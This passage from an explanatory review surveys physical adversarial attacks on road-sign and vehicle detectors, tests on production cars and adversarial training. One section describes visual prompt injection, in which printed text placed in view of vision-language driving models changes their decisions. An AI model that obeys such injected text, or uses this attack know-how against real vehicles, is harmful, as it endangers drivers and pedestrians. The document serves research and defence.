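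The two teams tested their patches under very different conditions. Du and colleagues filmed from heights of 40 and 60 metres, while most of the desert footage came from two to three times as high. They also computed each patch from hundreds of pictures of the street or car park where they later tested it. Hartnett and colleagues used existing collections of aerial and satellite pictures, none of which closely matched the desert. An attacker who can photograph the exact site beforehand therefore has a large advantage. The desert study is also limited evidence of safety, since Hartnett and colleagues describe their tests as far from comprehensive and some of their assessments as qualitative.

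Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patches on a car's roof with strips on the ground around it. In digital images, the strips lowered objectness by 85.5% on average and the roof patch by 72.6%. In physical tests on the side street, the roof patch worked better. The detector's score fell to 20–34% of normal with the roof patch, and to 43% and 75% in the two tests of the strips. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes in viewpoint disturb the strips' position relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with it. The physical results are probably not from new trials, because Woo and Lee cite Du and colleagues for them and the scenes, heights and patch sizes match.

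Hartnett and colleagues argue that a computed patch is interesting only if it works better than simpler methods, such as covering the target with a printout of an ordinary texture. Woo and Lee's digital tests allow this comparison. The detector's average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, was 56.2% on clean images, 6.0% with the computed roof patch, and 20.0% with a random pattern of the same size. The random pattern thus caused a drop over 70% as large as the computed patch did. The computed patch had a clearer advantage in objectness, which it lowered by 72.6%, compared with 29.1% for the random pattern. Woo and Lee report no physical results for a random pattern.

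Woo and Lee's conclusion that training with simulated weather doesn't help the attack also depends on the measure. When they added simulated rain, fog and snow to the views used to compute the roof patch, its effect on objectness fell from 72.6% to 53.8%. But the weather-trained patch lowered average precision further than the original patch did, to 4.1%, and the weather-trained strips also lowered it further than the original strips.

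### Why success rates are hard to compare

A patch that succeeds in digital tests may fail outdoors, even if the attacker has simulated the right kinds of change. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) tested two types of patch on versions of YOLO and found that their effect depended heavily on size, position, rotation, brightness and hue. The researchers tried to match these variables in digital images and the real world, but the results still differed.

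The size of a print can make a test easier than it sounds. Ji and colleagues devised a patch that follows the edge of a traffic sign and leaves its symbol uncovered. They printed altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, and cropped the photographs before classifying them. The attack succeeded 78.3% of the time on the classifier used to compute the patch. The rate was similar at angles of up to 15 degrees but fell with distance. A sign about 20 centimetres wide at 1.5 metres takes up as much of the picture as a 76-centimetre stop sign at 5.7 metres, so even the longest distance tested corresponds to a car that has almost reached the sign.

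Ji and colleagues also tested the printed signs on three classifiers they hadn't used to compute the patches, and the attack succeeded 43–52% of the time. But they had printed the examples that transferred best in digital tests, so an attacker who couldn't make that selection should expect a lower success rate.

A success rate also leaves out attacks that only lower confidence. When the edge patches failed to fool the classifier used to compute them, its confidence was on average 0.34 below the maximum of 1. On the other three classifiers, the shortfall was 0.22–0.27. Ji and colleagues measured these shortfalls from 1 rather than from the scores for unaltered prints, so the patches may not have caused all of the difference. But a confidence of about 0.66 would fall below a threshold of 0.7.

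## Road-sign recognition in production cars

A car photographs a stop sign many times as it approaches, but the driver sees only whether a symbol appears on the dashboard, not the confidence score for each photograph. Whether an attack on a production car succeeds therefore depends on how the car combines its detections, as well as on how far a sticker lowers each score.

### From a detection to the dashboard

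A detector searches each frame from the car's camera for signs and gives each candidate a box and a confidence score. Software discards the boxes that score below a threshold and links the rest from frame to frame, so that fifty boxes around the same stop sign count as one sign. It then determines whether to show the sign to the driver and, in some cars, whether the car should act on it.

Some road-sign systems only inform the driver, while others can pass a speed limit to the cruise control. Even when a car acts on its detections, later stages may cancel an error. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a study in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time, yet could leave the behaviour of the complete driving system unchanged. It also cites a counterexample in which patches on the road surface made a car using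 automated lane centring leave its lane before a driver could react. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) criticises attack studies for largely overlooking the human driver and built-in safety mechanisms such as automatic emergency braking.

### Demonstrations on single systems

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. The researchers altered speed limit signs without knowing how the car's system worked, and the signs fooled it consistently in real driving conditions.

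*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, describes better-known tests on two 2016 Teslas with cameras from Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance systems. The researchers made stickers that caused their own webcam-based classifier to misread signs. With the stickers on a 35 mph sign, the Teslas displayed a limit of 85. The researchers then removed stickers one by one and found that a small piece of tape was enough to cause the error. In a driving test, the cruise control adopted the false limit and the car began to accelerate, but the driver braked well before it reached 85 mph.

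The car accelerated only if it had an early version of the cruise control and the driver engaged it. A 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera did not appear to be vulnerable, though McAfee tested it only briefly. CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* reports that Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, but many of the older cars were still on the road. McAfee described the work as "highly academic at this time".

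Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* describes a drone that projected a fake speed limit sign onto a building. A Mobileye device in a passing car reported to the driver that the limit had risen from 30 to 90 km/h. The device couldn't steer, brake or accelerate the car. The projection was a counterfeit sign rather than an adversarial example, since a person would also have read it as 90 km/h.

Each of these demonstrations concerned one system or a closely related pair, so they don't show how common the weakness is.

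### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large test of commercial systems in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, and estimate that this sample accounts for at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. To protect the manufacturers, they listed five models, one of which they had not tested, and did not say which model produced which result.

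The researchers focused on hiding attacks, which try to make a car miss a real sign. They chose the three published attacks that had already hidden physical signs from models whose workings the attacker didn't know. One was the version of the stickered stop sign designed for detectors. They computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, hoping it would transfer to the cars. They targeted stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs.

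In each run, a researcher drove towards the altered sign at 5 mph. The attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign correctly. The tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate, with three runs of each.

Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, both against the stop sign function of the same car, and the other 28 failed in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Wang and colleagues conclude that some commercial systems can be much more vulnerable to transferred attacks than the models academics usually test, but that the attacks don't generally work on commercial systems. One of the three attacks had fooled a commercial system in its inventors' own tests, but that success did not carry over widely either.

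Three runs give little information about any one combination. An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three runs about 5% of the time. The 28 unsuccessful combinations are more informative together, because all 84 of their runs failed. If the runs were independent and their average success rate were 4%, the chance of 84 failures would be only about 3%.

### Signs that stay in memory

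Wang and colleagues found that many of the failures are probably caused by what they call spatial memorization, in which the system stores a sign's type and location until the car has passed that place. They showed each of four cars a stop sign for one second, then hid it. After 60 seconds, three of the cars still had the sign in memory.

Storing a sign after one good detection is sensible for ordinary driving, because a lorry may block the view of a sign that the camera captured a moment earlier. It also makes hiding a sign much harder, because an attack can fool the detector in nearly every frame and still fail if the system detects the sign once.

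When a car stores each sign it detects, the share of frames in which an attack works can differ from the attack's real success rate. Suppose a hiding attack always fails in one half of the approach and always works in the other. Counting frames gives a success rate of 50%, but the car detects the sign in the half where the attack fails and displays it on every approach, so the real rate is zero. Now suppose a pattern by an empty road makes the detector report a stop sign that isn't there, again in only one half of the approach. The frame count still gives 50%, but the car stores the false sign on every approach, so the real rate is 100%.

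More generally, suppose that a car has m separate opportunities to store a sign as it approaches, and that fᵢ is the chance that an attack works at the i-th one. If the opportunities are independent,

chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

With ten opportunities and the same chance at each, the results are:

| Chance of success at each opportunity | Hiding a real sign | Planting a false sign |
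|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

To hide a real sign, an attacker must keep its confidence score below the threshold at every opportunity, while planting a false sign requires a score above the threshold only once. Over enough opportunities, an attacker with a 10% chance of planting a false sign each time is therefore more likely to succeed than one with a 90% chance of hiding a real sign each time.

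A hiding attack would succeed much less often against a car that keeps detected signs in memory than against one that takes a majority vote across frames. The poster that fooled Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of frames in the lab would defeat a majority vote almost every time, but if a car with memory had ten independent opportunities to detect the sign, the poster would hide it only 22% of the time.

Real opportunities, like neighbouring frames, aren't independent. If the attack always worked at all ten or at none, a 90% chance at each would mean a 90% chance of hiding the sign, and a 10% chance at each would mean only a 10% chance of planting one. The figures for real cars probably fall between these and those in the table. Even then, memory can't make it easier to hide a sign or harder to plant one.

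### What the new metrics change

Wang and colleagues use this reasoning to turn frame-level results into estimates for a whole system. They divide the approach into stretches and measure the attack's success rate in each. They also need to know how many opportunities the car has to store the sign. If the system can detect it from a distance d, the car travels at speed v and storing a sign takes at least a time t, the number of opportunities is about

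m = d / (v × t)

For example, a car that can detect a sign from 30 metres, travels at 10 metres per second and needs 0.3 seconds to store a sign has ten opportunities. (These values are invented.)

The estimates are much less favourable to earlier hiding attacks. The success rate of white-box attacks falls from about 56% to about 7%. The estimate for transfer attacks is about 13%, not far from the 6.67% that the researchers measured on real cars. This suggests that memory could explain much of the difference between the original papers' results and the road tests, though the cars also use different detectors from those in the papers.

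The new metrics can also change which attack looks better. A design feature that raises frame-level success by more than 20 percentage points may raise system-level success by only about one point, because the car can still store the sign if the attack fails at a few points as the car approaches. When an earlier study included both a hiding and a planting attack, the old metric could make hiding look easier when it was much harder.

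These are calculations from tests on surrogate detectors, and they depend on assumptions about when a car stores a sign. The road tests are more direct evidence, but Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, so the results don't show how the cars would perform at night, in rain or at normal speeds.

The low speed may have made it harder to hide the sign than it would be in ordinary traffic. In the invented example, a car travelling at 5 mph would have about 45 opportunities to store the sign, compared with ten at 10 metres per second. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each opportunity would succeed less than 1% of the time at 5 mph, compared with 35% at 10 metres per second and 59% at 20. The 6.67% success rate is therefore not a safe upper limit for faster cars, although most of the 28 failed combinations may have had little effect on the detectors at any distance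 and so might also have failed at higher speeds.

The tests also involved only transfer attacks. An attacker who had a manufacturer's model could compute a pattern directly for it, and one who owned the same car could try many signs and keep those that worked, much as McAfee did with its stickers. Wang and colleagues therefore show that three existing attacks seldom transfer to current cars, but not that the cars would resist an attack designed for them. The display is also a limited measure, because a car may show a sign correctly even when the classifier's confidence has dropped almost to the threshold.

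### Planting false signs

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce pictures that look like graffiti or advertisements to a person but that a detector recognizes as a particular road sign. Memory should make this kind of attack easier. They computed the pictures using YOLO v5 as the detector and tested them on two production cars from different leading brands.

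One of the cars couldn't recognize stop signs, so the researchers mainly used a picture that imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign. On another car they used one that imitated a children crossing sign. They placed the pictures in front of the car or to the side and drove past ten times in each case, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. The cars showed the false sign in 97% of the runs. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away from the site to make sure it had cleared its memory.

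The reasoning about memory predicts the contrast with 6.67%, but memory may not explain all of it, because the two studies used different cars, signs and attack methods. A fair comparison would test the same cars with one method that can both hide and plant signs. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that two systems and two kinds of sign are a narrow basis for general conclusions.

In Ma and colleagues' tests on ordinary detectors, the picture that imitated a stop sign fooled the detector in 85.4% of cases on a sunny day but only 47.8% at night. They calculate that a system with memory would still register the false sign every time.

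A car may show a false sign on the dashboard without braking for it. In a simulator, Ma and colleagues' picture made the car stop in all ten runs, but pictures from earlier attacks never did. They attribute the difference to distance. Their picture worked from up to 30 metres away, while one of the earlier ones worked only within about 15 metres, which left the car too little time to react. One detection may therefore be enough to put a false sign in memory, but it has to happen early to affect the driving.

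The pictures were also more conspicuous than the idea of disguised signs suggests. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought the pictures showed a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs, but just 41% thought they were likely to appear in daily life. A driver might ignore such a picture, but a road inspector might well question it.

Ma and colleagues tried three defences that search for suspicious patches before the detector looks for signs. The most effective one against the attack still let it succeed 44% of the time, and no manufacturer could use it because the detector then found only 4% of real signs. With another, the detector still found 97% of real signs, but the defence gave little protection because the attack succeeded 83% of the time. The researchers suggest making detectors rely more on a sign's text, since people rely heavily on it and an attacker who added readable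 text would reveal the disguise.

### Driving systems that use language models

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which take in images and text and can explain their decisions in words. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes them as a strong alternative to older designs because they show promise in unexpected situations. However, it calls their robustness to printed patches a major concern.

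These systems are also vulnerable because they can follow instructions that appear in an image. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) changed such models' decisions by placing printed text in their view. This is the visual equivalent of the prompt injection in some phishing emails. Anyone nearby can read the text, so the attack doesn't depend on a hidden pattern.

The attack succeeded 81.8% of the time on DriveLM, a driving system, in simulation, and its highest success rate on a real robotic vehicle was at least 87%. In two of the researchers' examples, DriveLM correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign that simply told the car to proceed. The model behind it was GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs* reports that results varied greatly between models.

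Burbano and colleagues didn't test a production car, so their success rates can't be compared with the 97% that Ma and colleagues found. A commercial system that only looks for known signs can't follow a written instruction. The attack would matter to ordinary drivers if manufacturers let a vision-language model make driving decisions. Its effect would then depend on whether the rest of the car could override a bad decision, for instance by braking for a pedestrian when the model failed to.

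## How adversarial training works and what it does to a model's outputs

Adversarial training changes the model by training it on attacked images with their correct labels. Emergency braking, by contrast, can limit the harm from a misread sign but leaves the model as easy to fool as before.

### The objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Mądry and colleagues replaced that goal with a worst-case one:

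choose θ to minimize E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

As before, x is a picture, y its right label and L the loss. E is the average over pictures, and S is the set of permitted perturbations, such as those within a bound of 8/255. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding parameters that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

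Suppose model A's confidence in the right class is 0.99 for a clean picture and 0.20 under the worst permitted perturbation. For model B, the figures are 0.85 and 0.80. Model A has the lower loss under ordinary training, but model B has the lower loss under the min-max objective.

The objective is attractive because a low enough worst-case loss on a picture guarantees that no permitted attack can change the model's answer. If that loss is below 0.69, the confidence in the right class stays above 0.5 under every permitted perturbation. In practice, nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network, so training uses PGD, the multi-step gradient attack, which finds a high loss but may miss a higher one. The guarantee also doesn't cover perturbations outside S.

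### One step of training

Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 by repeating a short procedure many times. The computer takes a batch of training pictures and moves each one to a random point within the bound. With the weights fixed, it then takes seven PGD steps, each changing every pixel value by up to 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. Next, it computes the loss on the attacked pictures, using their original labels. Finally, it uses backpropagation to find how the loss depends on each weight and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The computer has to run the attack again for the next batch because perturbations computed for the old weights may not work well against the new ones.

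The last step treats the attacked pictures as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, but the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

Adversarial training also requires a large enough network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks this way, some learned to give every picture the same label, even though the same networks became accurate classifiers with ordinary training.

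Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a simpler version in 2014, using a one-step attack and weighting clean and attacked pictures equally. This training cut a network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86–90%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so training on them does little to help the network resist harmful ones.

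### The extra cost and cheaper variants

An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and each attack step adds one more of each. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that the usual 10-step attack multiplies the computation per training step by nine. The finished model takes no more computation to run, because the attacks happen only in training.

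Training against single-step attacks takes less computation than training against PGD, but Mądry and colleagues found that it fails when the perturbation bound is large. One-step attacks produce such a narrow range of perturbations that the network can learn to handle those alone. It then does badly on clean images and has no resistance to PGD. With a small bound, the loss is often close enough to linear for one step to find nearly the same perturbation as PGD, so single-step training works reasonably well.

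Later methods saved computation more reliably. "Fast" adversarial training computes each perturbation in one step from a random starting point. "Free" adversarial training uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights, and repeats each batch several times in a row.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. Let y be +1 for a stop sign and −1 for anything else, and let the raw score be w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. The margin is y times the score, so it is positive when the answer is right. A perturbation changes the margin by

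y(w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ)

As before, the worst perturbation moves every input by the full ε in the harmful direction, so each term lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|. Therefore

worst-case margin = clean margin − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

Goodfellow and colleagues published a version of this result, but their formula holds only for y = +1. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) gives the attacked input as x − εy·sign(w), which holds for both classes.

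The earlier stop sign classifier had 3,072 weights of size 0.03 and a score of 2. Its absolute weights sum to 92.16, and multiplying by 8/255 gives 2.89, the amount by which the attack lowers the score. Shrinking all the weights and the constant b by the same factor doesn't correct the answer, because the clean score and the drop shrink by that factor too. If the weights and b are halved, the clean score is 1 and the attacked score is about −0.45. The confidence under attack rises from 29% to 39%, but the answer is still wrong.

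Relying on fewer, more informative inputs reduces the attack's effect. Suppose another classifier uses 100 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.1, and gives the same sign a score of 1.5. The absolute values of its weights sum to 10, so the attack can lower the score by at most 0.31.

| Classifier | Clean confidence | Confidence under attack | Clean loss | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
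| 3,072 inputs, weights of 0.03 | 88% | 29% | 0.13 | 1.24 |
| 100 inputs, weights of 0.1 | 82% | 77% | 0.20 | 0.27 |

On this picture, the first classifier has the lower loss under ordinary training, and the second has the lower loss under adversarial training. The second is less confident about the clean sign, but the attack lowers its confidence by only 5 percentage points, compared with 59 for the first. Even with the second classifier, a system that ignored answers with confidence below 0.8 would miss the attacked sign.

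Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, observed a similar pattern in linear classifiers for handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels only weakly related to the answer, while adversarial training gave them none.

The formula resembles L1 weight decay, an older technique that adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adversarial training instead subtracts the penalty from the margin before computing the loss, so the penalty nearly disappears when the margin is large and the loss is almost flat. Weight decay keeps pushing the weights down regardless of the margin. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training with a bound of 0.25 worked well on a digit network, while a weight decay coefficient of even 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left the network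 with over 5% error on its training data.

### Results on clean and attacked pictures

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step white-box attack. Transfer attacks reduced accuracy less, to 64.2% with perturbations computed on a separately trained robust copy and to 86.0% with perturbations from an ordinary copy. An attacker who uses an ordinary model as a surrogate may therefore badly underestimate how vulnerable the target is.

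RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares such networks under the same attacks. Its standard test is AutoAttack, which *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, describes as a combination of white-box and black-box attacks. These are some of its results for CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255:

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
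| Original PGD method | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| "Free" | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.1% | 41.5% |
| "Fast" | PreActResNet-18 | 83.3% | 43.2% |
| PGD with 300 million synthetic pictures | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly under attack. The numbers in WideResNet names give the network's depth and width. On the same network, the "free" method's clean accuracy was about one point lower and its robust accuracy was 2.6 points lower.

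The last row shows the current leader, by Bartoldson and colleagues. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so they used image generators to make 6,000 times as many. Accuracy is much lower on harder tasks. The RobustBench leader for CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, correctly classifies 75.2% of clean pictures and 42.7% of attacked ones.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured how much clean accuracy the leaderboard's networks had lost. Where a published result existed for an ordinary network of exactly the same design, the average loss was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include many old networks. The current CIFAR-10 leader is only about one point below the much smaller ordinary network in the table, but almost six points below the best ordinary result Bunzel lists. Bunzel notes that the leaderboard's newest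 entry dates from 2024, so it may not include the best recent methods.

#### How far scale can go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of pictures. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the results, and E is the loss that would remain however large the network and the dataset became. B and E also depend on the quality of the pictures. Because N and D are in the denominators, each further increase in size brings a smaller gain.

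They predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the advanced AI chips available in 2024. Their largest run used a little over 10²¹ operations. Extrapolating by a factor of nearly a billion can't determine the ceiling precisely, but it is good evidence that scaling up the same method won't solve the problem soon.

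The ceiling may be partly due to the test itself. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people pictures that had fooled their best network. They estimate that people would also get only about 90% of attacked pictures right, because in the other 10% the perturbation had changed what the picture looked like. One attacked horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. At 32 by 32 pixels, a perturbation within the 8/255 bound can evidently change what a picture shows, and a network that answered as people do would be marked wrong on such pictures.

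### Effects on confidence

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same designs. The adversarially trained networks were consistently less over-confident, meaning that their average confidence in wrong answers was lower, even on clean pictures. Under PGD attack, the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, so a confidence threshold would have kept wrong answers and discarded right ones. The adversarially trained networks' confidence remained a useful guide to whether an answer was right.

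On clean pictures, though, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Lower confidence doesn't always mean better calibration, because a network can also be too unsure of its right answers. Grabinski and colleagues say that adversarially trained networks are not always better calibrated, especially on clean data. Their averages for CIFAR-10 networks on clean pictures suggest a large improvement, with a calibration error of 0.67 for ordinary networks and 0.19 for adversarially trained ones, but the 0.67 can't be right for networks that are about 95% accurate and highly confident. The measurements of over-confidence are therefore better evidence.

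More recently, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) did not find the improvement when they compared 11 pairs of ImageNet networks in *Beyond Accuracy*. Calibration on clean pictures was slightly worse with adversarial training, though the difference could easily be due to chance. They also found no significant link between robustness and calibration across all 326 networks in their study. These results fit the earlier ImageNet tests by Emde and colleagues, in which adversarial training improved calibration only under attack.

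In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have neglected under-confidence. They designed an attack that exposes it, and propose training on the examples it produces together with ordinary adversarial ones to improve robustness and calibration.

These changes can affect a system that uses a confidence threshold even when accuracy stays the same. With a threshold of 0.85, the system would accept the clean stop sign if it used the first linear classifier, which gives 88% confidence, but reject it if it used the second, which gives 82%. An operator who switches to an adversarially trained model therefore has to choose the threshold again, or the new model may report fewer real signs than the old one even without an attack.

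### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Tsipras and colleagues argue that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, and prove it for an artificial task with two classes. Each input has one strong feature, which indicates the right class 95% of the time, and many weak features, each of which varies widely and correlates only very slightly with the right class.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it points to the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can change each mean from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes the average point to the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 hardly affects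 it.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. To do better on clean inputs, a classifier must sometimes follow the weak features over the strong one. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes 100 errors on 10,000 inputs, 500 of which have a misleading strong feature. Even if all 100 errors fall among those 500, it must follow the weak features on the other 400, or 80% of them. The attacker can make the remaining 9,500 inputs look like those 500, with the weak features contradicting the strong one. The classifier then gets 80% of the 9,500 wrong, which leaves only 1,900 right answers, a robust accuracy of 19%.

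In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's clean error rate is at most e, its robust accuracy can't exceed

e × p / (1 − p)

More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict is in the task.

The proof is sound, but it only applies to real images if they resemble the artificial task. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that they don't. In four image datasets, they measured the distance from each image to the nearest one with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. On CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance between training images was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual attack bound of 0.031. On the other three datasets, it was between 3 and 36 times the usual bound after they excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images.

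If two classes are at least 2r apart, a perturbation smaller than r can't bring a picture closer to the wrong class than to its own, so a classifier that chose the nearest class would be accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods. They found that adversarially trained networks did much better on training pictures than on new ones. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, narrowed this gap for two related methods.

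The distances Yang and colleagues measured are weaker evidence than they look. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, two inputs from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, while the attack changes each feature by only 0.06. Any dataset drawn from that task would easily pass the distance test, yet no classifier for it can be both highly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on a sample don't prove the same for all possible pictures. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study of people, perturbations of 8/255 sometimes changed what a picture looked like, which is another reason for doubt.

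The leaderboard results better support Yang and colleagues' view. Between the original PGD method and the current leader, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 6.5 points and robust accuracy by almost 30. Larger networks and more data could therefore have prevented much of the early loss of accuracy. Researchers still don't know whether the rest is avoidable.

Comparisons between ordinary networks don't settle whether robustness lowers accuracy either. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found that the more accurate of 18 ImageNet networks tended to be less robust. Hesse and colleagues found the opposite tendency among their 326 networks. But these networks differ in design and training data as well as in robustness. In the 11 pairs that isolate the effect of adversarial training, it lowered average accuracy from 82% to 74%.

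### Overfitting and misleading tests

Ordinary networks often keep improving, or at least don't get worse, when training continues long after they have fitted the training pictures. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long adversarial training greatly reduced robust accuracy on new pictures. Stopping early matched the gains of almost every recent improvement to the method. A new technique can therefore look better than plain adversarial training just because its inventors trained the plain version for too long.

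A defence can also look strong because it was tested with a weak attack. Four published defences near the bottom of the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 have a robust accuracy between 0% and 1.4%, hardly better than no defence. Another scored 18.5% under AutoAttack, but stronger attacks reduced this to 7.4%.

MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations inside a trained network, seemed to raise the robust accuracy of the table's top model from 73.7% to 75.3%. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered the figure to 73.1%, below the model's score without the add-on. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack scores and still ranks MeanSparse first. Because AutoAttack can overestimate robustness in this way, the paper *RobustBench* encourages researchers to submit results from adaptive attacks.

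Extreme confidence can also make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose a perturbation reduces the gap between two raw scores from 4 to 1, which lowers the confidence from 98% to 73%. If all the raw scores are multiplied by 20, the model's answers stay the same, but the gap now falls from 80 to 20, and both confidences round to 1 at the precision most networks use. An attack guided by changes in confidence then detects no progress and may stop. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that some forms of adversarial training owe part of their apparent robustness to this effect. Rescaling the scores with temperature scaling significantly reduced the apparent robustness of over-confident models. A score that barely changes under attack is therefore poor evidence of robustness unless the tester has also tried rescaling.

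### Changes that the training did not include

The min-max objective covers only perturbations in S. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit network with a bound of 0.3 on the change to each pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the attack went slightly beyond that. The network was still considerably resistant to perturbations limited by their total size instead.

Grabinski and colleagues also tested an attack that makes random changes without using gradients. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ordinary networks did at least as well against it as adversarially trained ones. They concluded that adversarially trained networks overfit to the gradient attacks used in training. That seems too strong, because their ordinary network's accuracy collapsed under the same random attack on ImageNet, and AutoAttack includes black-box attacks that the leading networks largely withstand. The random attack may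 just have been weak on CIFAR.

The evidence is clearer that adversarial training carries over poorly to changes that look nothing like small pixel perturbations. In the 11 pairs that Hesse and colleagues tested, it raised the share of accuracy that survived gradient attacks from 12% to 52%. For common image faults, such as JPEG compression and altered contrast, the share went from 66% to 62%, a difference small enough to be chance. The networks also came to rely much more on shape than on texture, which is closer to how people recognize objects, but this didn't make them noticeably better at handling those faults.

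In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on random perturbations, geometric masks, altered objects and changes of style. Further adversarial training made ResNet-50, a common network, more robust to new structural changes but not to new colours. Across all the models, ten times as much training data lowered the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size by 13.4%. They conclude that data quality, network design and the training objective matter more than scale alone.

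## Adversarial training tested against physical attacks

A sticker greatly changes a small part of an image, whereas most adversarial training uses faint noise spread over every pixel. Whether the training helps against stickers therefore depends on which attacks the model trained on. Test results also depend on which attack the researchers tried, and whether they printed and photographed it or only added it to digital images.

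Studies differ on all of these points. Wu and colleagues trained face and road-sign classifiers. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, trained road-sign detectors, and Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained person detectors. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, trained sign classifiers on simulated damage. Two other studies used printed attacks. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) covers clothes that hide the wearer from a detector, and *ARMOR* (2026) covers a patch on a car's roof.

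In the table, the figures in brackets are for ordinary training.

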